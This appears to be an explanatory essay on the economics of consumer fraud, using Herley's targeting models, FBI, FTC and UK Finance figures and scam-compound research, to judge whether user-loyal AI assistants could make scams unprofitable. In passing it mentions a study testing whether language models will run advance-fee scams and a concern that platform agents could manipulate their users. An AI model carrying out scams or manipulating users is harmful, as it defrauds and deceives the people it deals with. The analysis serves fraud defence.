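# Can user-loyal AI assistants protect ordinary people from AI-enabled fraud? The economics of attack and defence

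## Consumer fraud and the idea of an assistant that works for its user

Consumer fraud is the deception of private individuals for financial gain. It includes fake investments, sham romances, callers who pose as a bank or tax office, and online shops that never deliver. All of it depends on persuasion, which used to require a person to write the letters, make the calls and keep the conversation going. Artificial intelligence (AI) that writes and speaks fluently can do much of this work cheaply, so criminals can afford to tailor a story to each target. The same technology could also work for the target, as an assistant that reads incoming messages, checks strangers' claims and reviews payments before they leave the account. Such assistants might make fraud unprofitable, or they might only push it towards people who don't have one. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how a scam runs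 and where the money goes.

### The course of a scam

A scammer contacts the victim, engages them with some scheme and then asks for a payment under a false pretext. Bagdoyan (2026) gave this outline to the US Congress on behalf of its audit office in *Consumer Protection*. After the victim pays, the scammer still has to cash out, which means moving the money somewhere that banks and police cannot reach.

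The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes a case with all four steps. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase. An email that seemed to come from the title company, the firm that handles the paperwork and money in an American property sale, gave instructions for a bank transfer of more than $1.3 million. The scammers needed little persuasion, because a buyer at that stage expects such a message. The money went to an account whose owner was also a victim, in this case of an overpayment scam, in which the target receives a payment, keeps part of it and forwards the rest. The scammers had told this person to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. People who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on are called money mules, and they do not always know that it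 is stolen.

This case ended well because the FBI got the account frozen while it still held the buyer's money, along with transfers from other victims. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account a month later, the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. But the FBI team that requests these freezes handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and secured $679 million, equal to only about 4 per cent of the cyber-enabled fraud losses reported to the bureau that year.

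Persuasion takes far longer in cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other scheme in the FBI's figures. Scammers make contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon move the conversation to a private messaging service. There the victim meets supposed experts, sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform and watches fake profits grow. The scammers offer loans so that the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw, they demand "taxes" and "fees", then vanish. Some victims later hear from scammers who falsely offer to recover the money.

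### Who makes the payment

Banks sort fraud by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud a third party makes it, for instance with stolen card details, while in authorised payment fraud a criminal tricks the account holder into making it. British banks publish separate totals for each type. The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the industry's trade body, and the averages are losses divided by cases.

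| UK, 2025 | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | £576.4 million | 248,070 | about £2,320 |
| Unauthorised | £703.4 million | 3,814,128 | about £184 |

A case here is one defrauded card or account, so a person with two stolen cards counts twice, but the two types of fraud still differ clearly. Unauthorised fraud is frequent and mostly small, and banks handle it fairly well. By their own count, they stopped 70p of every £1 criminals tried to take this way, and they refund nearly all card victims. Authorised fraud is rarer and costs over twelve times as much per case.

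An authorised scam is also harder for a bank to catch. The real customer is using their own device and password at an ordinary hour, so the signals a bank usually checks look legitimate (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026, *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*). Victims may also have less chance of a refund. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of Zelle, a bank-owned American payment network. In 2023 its three largest owner banks reimbursed victims of authorised scams 12 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for unauthorised fraud. Britain now requires banks to reimburse many losses from authorised scams. In the scheme's first year, victims got back 88 per cent of the losses it covered.

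UK Finance further divides authorised fraud by whether the money reached the party the victim meant to pay, and this division may matter most for an assistant. The Missouri buyer meant to pay a real firm, but a criminal redirected the money. Checking that the account belongs to the intended payee can be enough to stop this, and redirection has fallen from over half of British authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. In an investment scam, the intended payee is the fraudster. Losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance says that people who believe in the payee go ahead despite warnings, and that the first payments are often too small to look odd. Some of the rise reflects old frauds that victims took years to discover, though UK Finance doubts that this accounts for all of it.

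The line between authorised and unauthorised fraud is less clear than it looks in the table. Criminals now talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect their cards, then make the payment themselves. Although this counts as unauthorised fraud in the statistics, it starts with the criminal deceiving the cardholder in conversation, so an assistant that could interrupt that conversation would help here too.

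### How much people lose

The FBI recorded $17.7 billion in losses to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, told Congress in 2026 that consumers' losses to fraud may have been "as high as $195.9 billion" in 2024, about eleven times the FBI's figure for 2025.

Differences in what the FBI and FTC count explain little of this. The FBI counts fraud committed using the internet or other technology. Its total includes $3.0 billion from business email compromise, a scam aimed largely at firms, in which criminals hijack or imitate a correspondent's email to divert a payment. The FTC's database covers consumer fraud of any kind, however it is committed, and draws on many other agencies, including the FBI. But the two agencies' totals for reported losses are close. The FTC's total for 2025 was $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's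 *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

Nearly all of the gap comes from an adjustment for victims who never report. The FTC (2025) set out the method in its annual report on older consumers. It rests on a study by the economist Devesh Raval, who took the customer records from nine of the agency's own fraud cases and looked for the same people in its complaint database. Where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0 per cent of the victims had complained. Where it was higher, 6.7 per cent had. The FTC then divided the losses reported for 2024 by those rates:

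- losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.020 ≈ $7.7 billion
- losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $188 billion

Together these give the $195.9 billion, allowing for rounding. The second line is the weak point. Of the $12.6 billion, $11.8 billion came from people who had lost $10,000 or more, and none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large. So about nine-tenths of the headline estimate depends on a reporting rate that nobody had measured for losses of that size. Someone who has lost a retirement fund is surely more likely to complain than someone who has lost $1,500, but how much more likely is unknown. The FTC therefore also calculated the total at the opposite extreme, assuming that every victim who lost $10,000 or more files a report. That lowers it to $31.3 billion, which the agency calls very conservative.

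The estimated total depends on the multiplier. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplied the FBI's 2025 total for all internet crime losses by about seven. Bagdoyan told Congress that American agencies have neither a common definition of a scam nor a government-wide estimate, so no official figure settles which total is right. The FBI's complaint form has no box for scams, so analysts classify each complaint from the victim's account.

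The $195.9 billion is thus best treated as an upper bound and the reported totals as a lower bound, with the true figure well away from both. AI's share is even harder to measure. Complaints that mention it account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in the FBI's total for all internet crime. The distribution of losses is better established than their total. Of the people who told the FTC in 2024 that they had lost money, 13 per cent had lost $10,000 or more, and they account for 93 per cent of the reported losses. An assistant that missed most petty frauds but stopped the rare large transfer would therefore save most of the money.

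### An assistant that works for its user

A user-loyal assistant here means an AI agent that acts for its user and puts the user's interests before those of its maker, advertisers or sellers. An agent is a program that can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) describe a similar idea, the agent advocate, in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They compare it to a lawyer, who represents one party, rather than a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two. Their standard is stricter because an agent advocate serves only its user, and they would like it to run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Lawyers and companies attach further meanings to loyalty, which this definition leaves aside for now.

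People already have some protection against fraud, but each kind covers only part of the process. A spam filter sorts messages as they arrive, but does nothing once the victim has replied and the conversation has moved to another app. A bank's fraud monitor checks the payment, usually without any information about the weeks of conversation that led to it. An assistant with access to mail, messages and accounts could connect the conversation to the payment, linking, for example, a new friend in March, a trading site that nobody had heard of before April, and a transfer in May.

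Platform companies have begun to offer some protection against scams. In *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning*, Kaganovich and Stone (2026), who work for Google, describe the company's tools for Android phones. The software can answer a suspicious call on the owner's behalf and warn of scam-like patterns during a conversation, with the analysis done on the phone itself. If an unknown caller gets someone to share their screen while a participating banking app is open, the phone can pause the action for 30 seconds to break the sense of urgency. These tools protect users, and for most scams Google's interests match theirs. A platform-run agent differs from a loyal one when those interests conflict, for example when the seller of a doubtful investment advertises on the platform. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to favour the company's own products and those of its advertisers. Because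 such an agent would have as much information about its user as a close friend does, they fear it could manipulate that user more effectively than any present-day advertisement.

A loyal assistant must sometimes question its user's instructions. The victim of an authorised fraud wants the payment to go through, and an assistant that simply obeyed would complete the scam sooner. But an assistant that overrules its user is not much better, and Kapoor and colleagues object to platform agents partly because companies could use them to police what people do. The assistant can instead investigate, warn, and perhaps delay a payment on terms the user accepted beforehand. Some evidence suggests that an outside warning can work even late in a scam. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of these, 78 per cent did not know they were being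 deceived, and by the bureau's own estimate, its contact saved the group $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. However, a call from a federal agent may carry more weight than a notice from an app.

Some AI agents already have part of the access that a protective assistant would need. Kapoor and colleagues record that by 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released agents that could operate a web browser or a virtual computer for their users. They expected narrow agents at first, such as one to answer work email and another to order groceries, and later a single "digital concierge" that would handle most of what a person does online. Such a concierge would have much of the necessary access, but that would not guarantee its loyalty to the user. Kapoor and colleagues class Google among the dominant platforms and OpenAI among the companies that aspire to become one. Fraudsters would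 also have a reason to deceive any agent that can spend its user's money.

### The balance between a scammer and one person

In the study of conflict, the offence-defence balance is how much protection a defender can buy for each unit that an attacker spends. To defend against fraud, an individual must pay for the assistant, spend time on it and accept that it will wrongly hold back some genuine messages and payments. The scammer bears the cost of approaching that person and seeing the attempt through. The scammer need not succeed often, because what matters is the expected profit per person approached, which is the chance of a payment times the sum the scammer keeps, minus the cost of the attempt.

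Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scammer spends $1 on each person approached and one in a thousand pays $2,000. The expected takings are $2 per person and the profit is $1. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents and doubles the success rate, takings rise to $4 and profit to $3.90. If everyone approached has an assistant, it must block 72.5 per cent of the payments that would otherwise go through to bring profit back to $1.

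In the example, an assistant that blocked more than 72.5 per cent of payments would lower the scammer's expected profit by more than AI raises it. The scam would still be profitable unless the assistant blocked at least 97.5 per cent. Before AI, when each attempt cost a dollar, blocking half would have been enough to eliminate the profit. Most of the increase in the required rate comes from the fall in cost rather than from the better success rate. With the cost at 10 cents and success still at one in a thousand, the assistant would already need to block 95 per cent.

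## How a scammer makes a profit and chooses targets

The scammer in the last example approached everyone at the same cost and relied on the average return. In most scams, someone has to choose which replies to follow up and which conversations to drop, and every hour spent on a person who never pays is a loss. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, saw that scammers have false positives, as spam filters and medical tests do. A scammer's false positives are the people who seem worth pursuing but never pay. A scam can fail even when plenty of people would fall for it, because finding them costs too much.

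### The profit equation

In a population of N people, a share d are viable targets, meaning that a given scam would extract money from them. Herley calls d the victim density. Pursuing a viable target brings a net profit of G, and pursuing anyone else loses C. Being wealthy or trusting doesn't make someone viable if their bank reverses the transfer, or if they believe the story for a month but then refuse to pay.

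The scammer cannot see who is viable and has to guess. Let tp be the share of viable people the scammer pursues, and fp the share of non-viable people pursued by mistake (the letters stand for true and false positives). The scammer then pursues d·tp·N people who pay and (1−d)·fp·N who don't, so the expected return is

E = (d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

The simplest policy is to pursue everybody, which makes tp and fp both equal to 1. That is profitable only if d·G is greater than (1−d)·C, or, rearranged,

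d > C/(G + C)

If 1 per cent of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C. The threshold is the same if the scammer picks people at random, because this reduces gains and losses in the same proportion.

In the last section's invented example, G was $1,999 and C was $1, so the break-even density was 1 in 2,000. Cutting C to 10 cents lowers that density to 1 in 20,000, which is why an assistant then had to block so many more payments to remove the profit.

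### Where to draw the line

When density is below break-even, the scammer has to be selective. Herley supposes that the scammer gives each person a score, x, based on everything observable about them, such as where they live and what work they do. The scammer then pursues everyone who scores above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off adds more viable people, but also more who aren't viable. A graph of tp against fp for every possible cut-off is called an ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the scammer pursues nobody, and ends at the top right, where the scammer pursues everybody. It climbs steeply at first, because the highest scorers are the most likely to be viable, and flattens as the cut-off drops.

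The best cut-off follows from the profit equation. Suppose the scammer lowers it slightly, so that tp rises by Δtp and fp by Δfp. Per head of population, the additional viable people bring in d·G·Δtp and the additional mistakes cost (1−d)·C·Δfp. Lowering the cut-off pays until these two amounts are equal, which happens where

Δtp/Δfp = ((1−d)/d)·(C/G)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. At this point, the last person worth pursuing has a C/(G+C) chance of being viable, and everyone with a higher score has a better chance. If viable people are rare or mistakes are expensive, the required slope is steep, which puts the scammer at the bottom left of the curve. There, the scammer pursues only people who are almost certain to be viable and leaves most viable people alone, because reaching them would mean wasting effort on too many people who aren't viable.

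To put numbers on this, Herley assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The mean is 0 for non-viable people and μ for viable ones. The scammer's skill is the probability, A, that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one, which also equals the area under the ROC curve. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

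μ = √2·Φ⁻¹(A)

A scammer who ranks such pairs correctly 90 per cent of the time (a "90 per cent classifier") has μ = 1.81. Herley's paper gives 1.18, evidently a misprint, since the results in the text match 1.81. For 95 and 99 per cent, μ is 2.33 and 3.29. If S is the required slope, the cut-off x* and the two shares are

x* = μ/2 + ln(S)/μ, tp = Φ(μ − x*), fp = 1 − Φ(x*)

Herley's main example uses the 90 per cent classifier and a gain nine times the cost of a failed attempt. The last row of the table is an illustration calculated from the other figures.

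| G/C = 9 | d = 1 in 10 | d = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Required slope | 1 | 11 |
| Viable people pursued (tp) | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Non-viable people pursued (fp) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims, as a share of the population | 8.18% | 0.34% |
| Everyone pursued, as a share of the population | 24.6% | 1.63% |
| Profit per head of population | 0.57 × C | 0.018 × C |

When the density of viable people is 1 in 10, a scammer who pursued everybody would exactly break even, so all of the profit comes from choosing whom to pursue. If density falls tenfold, the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24 and the profit by a factor of about 32. The scammer loses both because there are fewer viable people and because a smaller share of them is worth looking for.

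Herley's abstract gives a larger figure, in which a tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims a thousandfold. That applies when victims are very rare, with density falling from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and G is 100 times C. In a population of 200 million, for example, the number of victims would fall from about four to practically none. The factor of 24 is a better guide for scams common enough to worry about.

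Smaller reductions in density also reduce the number of victims more than proportionally. If density falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a scammer following the best policy finds 21.3 per cent of viable people instead of 34 per cent, and the number of victims falls by more than two-thirds. Assistants that made half of the viable people impossible to rob would have this effect, provided that scammers could not tell who had one. Herley also suggests planting false targets to lower the density.

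### How scammers learn whom to pursue

The analysis so far assumes that the scammer is already skilled at choosing targets, but scammers have to learn this skill from examples of people who paid. Herley describes this as a Catch-22, because accurate selection matters most when victims are rare, which is also when there are the fewest examples to learn from.

When viable targets are rarer, the same clues also leave a scammer less sure of having found one. Suppose that 1 per cent of the population is viable, and that a person with certain features has a 90 per cent chance of being viable. If only 1 in 100,000 people were viable, the same features would imply a chance of about 0.9 per cent. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) gives 0.09 per cent, but it uses an approximation that fails for probabilities as high as 90 per cent. Even at the corrected figure, people with these features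 who are not viable would outnumber those who are by more than 100 to one.

Herley compares finding viable targets with medical screening. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the scammer needs one success in every 20 attempts, the features used for selection must be 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. Mammograms, after decades of research, flag women who have cancer about 14.5 times as often as women who don't. Herley also calculates the effect of overconfidence. A scammer who overestimates the density of viable people tenfold and the gain fivefold, and mistakes a 90 per cent classifier for a 99 per cent one, would make about one seven-thousandth of the expected amount.

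These comparisons may make the defence look a little stronger than it is, because scammers don't have to start from the whole population. Herley notes that people who have already fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up that promises to recover their money. A list of past victims is a small population with a high density of viable targets, so a scammer who has one avoids much of the difficulty of finding them.

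### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Selection matters only if pursuing people is expensive, and for some attacks it is not. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) separates attacks by how their total cost grows with the number of people targeted. In a scalable attack, such as bulk email, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. In a non-scalable attack, the cost doubles because each person takes a separate effort. Herley says that in a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible" (quoted in Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, 2010).

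One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each target at the American minimum wage could have approached 386 people for the same money. To earn as much, that attacker would have to make about 900,000 times as much per person. Tailoring the message helps, but by far less than that. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails (fake messages meant to obtain passwords) succeeded with 16 per cent of recipients and targeted ones with 72 per cent, a 4.5-fold improvement. With the same improvement, tailoring the spam campaign would have been worthwhile only if it added no more than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each message, too little to pay for any human work.

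Attackers who work by hand therefore have to look for people with far more to lose than average, because anyone else is barely worth an hour of their time. This strategy works only if wealth is concentrated among a few people and outsiders can see who they are. Herley states that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure seems much too low, but the argument holds as long as the wealthy are a small minority.

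This is why Herley counted spear phishing, which tailors deceptive messages to the individual recipient, as non-scalable. Somebody had to look up each recipient's employer, colleagues or habits. Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a series of charges to release a fortune that doesn't exist, combines scalable and non-scalable work. The opening email goes to millions of people at almost no cost, but each reply begins a long exchange that Herley calls "a non-scalable effort in manipulation". Both classifications were reasonable when only a person could research a target or keep up a conversation. They no longer hold to the extent that software can do either cheaply.

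### The puzzle of the Nigerian email

Advance-fee fraud also gave Herley's 2012 paper its title, "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" Of the scam emails on a website that collects them, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 per cent named another West African country. The association with fraud was by then so familiar that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". Scammers could easily have named a different country, since they were already inventing details such as a dead minister and a secret deposit box.

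Herley argues that an implausible email filters out people who are unlikely to pay. Sending it costs almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes the scammer's time. People who recognise the story, look it up or ask a relative about it don't reply. Few people do, but an unusually large share of them will go on to pay. A more believable email would bring in more replies and probably more victims, but also many people who would see through the scheme after several days of correspondence.

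In an invented example, a believable email draws 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. An absurd email draws 100 replies and 7 payments of the same size. If each conversation costs the scammer $20, the believable email loses $10,000 and the absurd one makes $5,000. If each conversation costs $1, the believable email makes $9,000 and the absurd one makes $6,900. The believable email is more profitable when a conversation costs less than about $3.33.

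The reasoning is sound, but it may not describe real scammers. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* identifies the main weakness, which is that Herley counted the emails people sent and had no data on which ones made money. Beginners may be flooding the internet with clichés that hardly ever work, while a few more skilled scammers do better with other stories. The familiar email would then be "the weapon of the weak scammer" and not a filter. Imitation could also explain why the Nigerian story is so common. If the first successful scammers were Nigerian and taught friends and relatives, the story would spread through West Africa, which fits the list of countries in Herley's data. Naming Nigeria also has a practical advantage, because some victims travel to inspect the deal, and a Nigerian scammer can arrange a fake minister more easily in Lagos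 than in Bucharest.

The same article proposes testing whether many scammers elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian, despite the trouble involved. If they do, that would support Herley's theory, though not decisively. If scam emails become more believable as AI spreads, that would do little to decide between the theories, because both predict it. Herley's theory predicts it because conversations take less effort, and the unskilled-scammer theory predicts it because unskilled people get help with their writing.

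Two further objections concern who answers such emails. Digitopoly's *Why don't scammers say they are from somewhere else?* (2012) observes that an obvious scam may attract vigilantes, who reply because they recognise the fraud and are some of the most expensive false positives. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* reports a researcher's finding that the victims were mostly well-educated Westerners, among them professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This finding fits poorly with Herley's description of the ideal target as simply the most gullible person. It is less of a problem for his model, because professionals have more money to send and the model requires only that people who reply are more likely to pay than those who don't.

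### Why careless people often escape

Security specialists like to say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true of one person facing one determined attacker, who can try every approach until something works. It cannot be true of everybody, since internet users far outnumber criminals. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that an attacker who goes after a crowd faces the sum of everyone's efforts. The attack is profitable only if

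(1 − s)·Σ pᵢGᵢ > C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the scam, Gᵢ is the attacker's gain if they do, s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of reaching all N people. Each person who takes more care slightly lowers the sum over all N people. If that sum falls below the cost, the attack stops for everyone, including those who took no care.

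Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it. Hardly anyone will therefore lose money by using their dog's name, even though it is a terrible password.

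So careless people can benefit from the efforts of others, but only as long as the attacker cannot easily tell who they are. If the careless dog owners could be persuaded to identify themselves, the average over the crowd would no longer protect them. On Herley's account, the Nigerian email gets its victims to identify themselves in this way. Widespread use of assistants could likewise protect people without them or leave them exposed, depending on whether scammers can tell the two groups apart.

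### Getting the money out

The factor s, the chance that a provider stops the fraud, can be large. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that breaking into bank accounts is the easy part of the business. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they allow a transfer with only a password if they can reverse it later. A thief needs a money mule to get money that the bank can't take back.

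In their example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 on by an irreversible method. When the fraud comes to light, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. This leaves the thief with $8,100 and the mule $8,100 in debt. If the mule cannot pay, the bank bears the loss.

Banks soon notice such an account, so a mule is useful for only one or two transfers, and new mules take persuading. Florêncio and Herley estimate that one network of infected computers was collecting bank passwords so fast that using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. They also cite the technology company Cisco's estimate that there might be 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle. Criminals were offering stolen credentials for 5 per cent or less of the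 money in the accounts, which also suggests that most of the value lay in getting the money out. If so, making passwords harder to steal might have no effect on losses.

This carries over only partly to authorised fraud, because the victim does some of the mule's work. Someone who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake trading platform has turned their own bank balance into a payment that is very hard to reverse. Fraud by bank transfer still needs mules, as in the Missouri property case, so mules remain a bottleneck for those scams but are less of one for cryptocurrency scams.

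Herley's model has held up better than his view of how much money was at stake. In 2014, Herley cited estimates of worldwide revenue of $97 million for false antivirus software and $10 million for the scam in which a supposed friend is stranded abroad without money, and concluded that there was much less money at stake than people assumed. Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud alone are now many times larger. That kind of fraud needs a long conversation with each victim, so it does not scale under Herley's classification, but it can still be profitable because the gain from each victim is so large.

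### Large gains and small costs

A large G relative to C lowers the required slope, so more people are worth pursuing. Herley warns that it also brings long losing streaks. In one example, G is 1,000 times C, 1 person in 10,000 is viable, and the scammer has $10,000 and spends $20 per attempt. If every attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of running out of money before finding a victim is about 61 per cent.

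This overstates the danger. The chance is about 1 in 1,000 only for the last person worth pursuing, at the cut-off. If that were the average, the scammer would at best break even. With the 90 per cent classifier, for example, the average chance at the best cut-off is about 1 in 410, and the scammer has about a 30 per cent risk of spending the whole budget without finding a victim.

That is still a serious risk for somebody working alone, who might prefer to pursue only safer prospects. A scammer who insisted on one success in every 20 attempts would pursue about 1.2 per cent of viable people, rather than 36 per cent. An organisation running thousands of conversations at once has much less reason for such caution, because its results will be close to the average. Variance therefore protects people mostly from small operators.

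A more basic assumption is that C is above zero. If failed attempts cost nothing, the break-even density is also zero, and the scammer should pursue everyone. Herley gives three reasons why attempts cannot be free. If they were, everybody would be attacked continuously, and spam would swamp all other internet traffic. Software and infrastructure also cost money to set up, and turning access into money is hard. When the victim makes the payment, the third reason affects G more than C, because the scammer has nothing to cash out until somebody pays. The other two do show that C is above zero, but profit depends on how C compares with G. If G is $2,000 and a failed attempt costs $20, pursuing everyone breaks even when 1 person in 101 is viable. If a failed attempt costs two cents, 1 in 100,001 is enough.

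C also varies from one failure to the next. In Herley's model, the scammer decides once whether to pursue someone and then bears the full cost. Real scammers learn as they go, and in the simulations by Satyam and colleagues, a scammer who suspects that many targets are decoys gives up on conversations sooner. Quitting early reduces C for each failure but also loses some people who would have paid.

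*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether language models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, gives three ways such a scam can be profitable. Tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) can be very cheap, most of the conversations can be with people who will pay, or the payoff can be high enough to cover the cost of talking to everyone else. These correspond to a low C, accurate selection and a high G in Herley's condition.

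## What scam businesses earn and spend

Scam businesses don't publish accounts, so estimates of their earnings and spending are rough and come from former workers, victims' complaints and traced cryptocurrency payments. The best-documented business is cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which scammers hold long conversations with victims and take large sums. Criminal syndicates run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, and many of the people who type the messages are victims of human trafficking.

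### Inside a scam compound

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In these scams, also known as pig butchering, a scammer builds a romance or friendship online and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher positions and included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

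The researchers divide the scam into three stages: hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people on dating apps. Within the first few conversations, they have to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, which the team uses to decide whether to continue. In the line stage, workers pose as an invented person and message the target daily for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Once the victim trusts this person, senior staff take over for the sinker stage and extract the money.

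Workers screen people for wealth and for signs that they are easy to manipulate, such as loneliness and eagerness to connect. They drop anyone who has little money, seldrom replies, keeps expressing doubts or doesn't warm to them. This applies Herley's cut-off in steps, so workers lose little time on most failures. They lose the most on people who chat for two months and then refuse to pay. Sceptics rule themselves out when they receive the Nigerian email, whereas workers in compounds find them by asking questions. If persistent doubt is enough to get someone dropped, an assistant that prompted its user to keep asking awkward questions in the first week might end some scams without proving that they were scams.

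According to the paper's abstract, 87 per cent of scam labour goes into conversations that software could readily take over. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped using survivors' floor plans and staffing data. The other 13 per cent worked on the sinker stage, management, laundering and technology. The proportions may differ in other compounds, but the insiders consistently said that low-level workers do the talking and senior specialists take the money.

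### What the scams take in

Gressel and colleagues repeat a widely quoted figure of $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency. It comes from *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* by Griffin and Mei (2024), finance researchers at the University of Texas, who measured flows into accounts linked to scams, not victims' losses. They began with about 4,700 cryptocurrency addresses that scammers had told victims to pay. Most of the money had gone to addresses on the Ethereum network, so they followed it from there to accounts at exchanges, where customers can turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. To leave out victims' accounts, they counted those that had received more than $100,000, since scammers rarely send victims that much, then added others that seemed to have the same owners. Between January 2020 and February 2024, $75.3 billion flowed into these accounts.

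*Time* magazine reported this as money that scammers had "likely stolen". *More On Pig Butchering* (2024), a blog post about the study, argues that the total counts some money twice, because scammers move funds from one exchange to another. Its conservative figure of $35.1 billion excludes all money that came from an exchange. But victims usually buy their cryptocurrency at exchanges, so this figure also leaves out real losses.

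A later version of the study puts the flow at $27.8 billion a year for 2021 to 2023, with a range of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion depending on how strictly the money is traced. The total can include other criminal income, such as the ransom payments Griffin and Mei found among the transactions they traced. They still think it is more likely too low than too high, because they stopped tracing at addresses they could not identify and left out Tron, another cryptocurrency network that scammers use. Their firmest figure for losses is about $5.6 billion a year, which reached the scammers' networks from five exchanges open to Western customers in transfers averaging just over $12,000. They treat this as a lower bound on what victims using those exchanges lost.

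Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, counts scams of every kind. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) that scammers had received at least $14 billion in 2025, and that the figure would probably pass $17 billion as the company identified more of their addresses. Such revisions can be large. Griffin and Mei quote a 2024 Chainalysis estimate of $4.6 billion for 2023, but Burns Koven says each of the past five years has exceeded $12 billion.

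Losses per victim are high. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with an average loss of about $117,000. Griffin and Mei cite a survey of 550 victims in which Americans lost an average of $210,760 and a median of $100,000. Both sources probably overrepresent large losses, because people who lose more have more reason to complain or join a victims' group. Across all types of cryptocurrency scam, Chainalysis puts the average loss at only $2,764 in 2025, up from $782 a year earlier, according to Investment Executive. Chainalysis attributes the rise to better targeting, but a shift towards types of scam that take more from each victim would also raise the average.

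Mass fraud used to bring in far less. The spam campaign that sent 350 million emails earned $2,800, about a fortieth of what the average complainant now reports losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

### What the scammers spend

Equipment costs almost nothing by comparison. An identity for registering a dating or social media profile costs $70 to $100. A survivor of a Cambodian compound had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment site, including the source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Mass text-message scams cost even less per target. Burns Koven describes a kit called Lighthouse, which has hundreds of templates for fake websites. Criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites in 20 days, and those sites attracted well over a million potential victims. That is only a handful per site, which makes sense only if each additional site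 costs next to nothing.

Workers cost more. In *85% Surge in Human Trafficking Driven by Stablecoins*, Barrientos reports that Chainalysis found compounds offering bounties of $8,888 to $22,000 for each trafficked worker. *More On Pig Butchering* describes two families who paid ransoms of $7,190 and $6,100 to free relatives from a camp in Myanmar. A compound that releases a worker for about $7,000 can presumably find a replacement for a similar price, so the bounties may overstate the usual cost. Compounds also recover some of their spending by charging workers inflated prices, and one insider was even billed for "breathing seaside air".

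Suppose that a worker costs a syndicate $20,000 a year, with $15,000 going to a bounty and $5,000 to food, guards and bribes. If the worker handles 30 month-long conversations at a time, that makes 360 conversations a year at about $56 each. If the syndicate keeps $80,000 per victim after paying its launderers and senior staff, it breaks even when one conversation in 1,440 leads to a payment, which is one victim per worker every four years.

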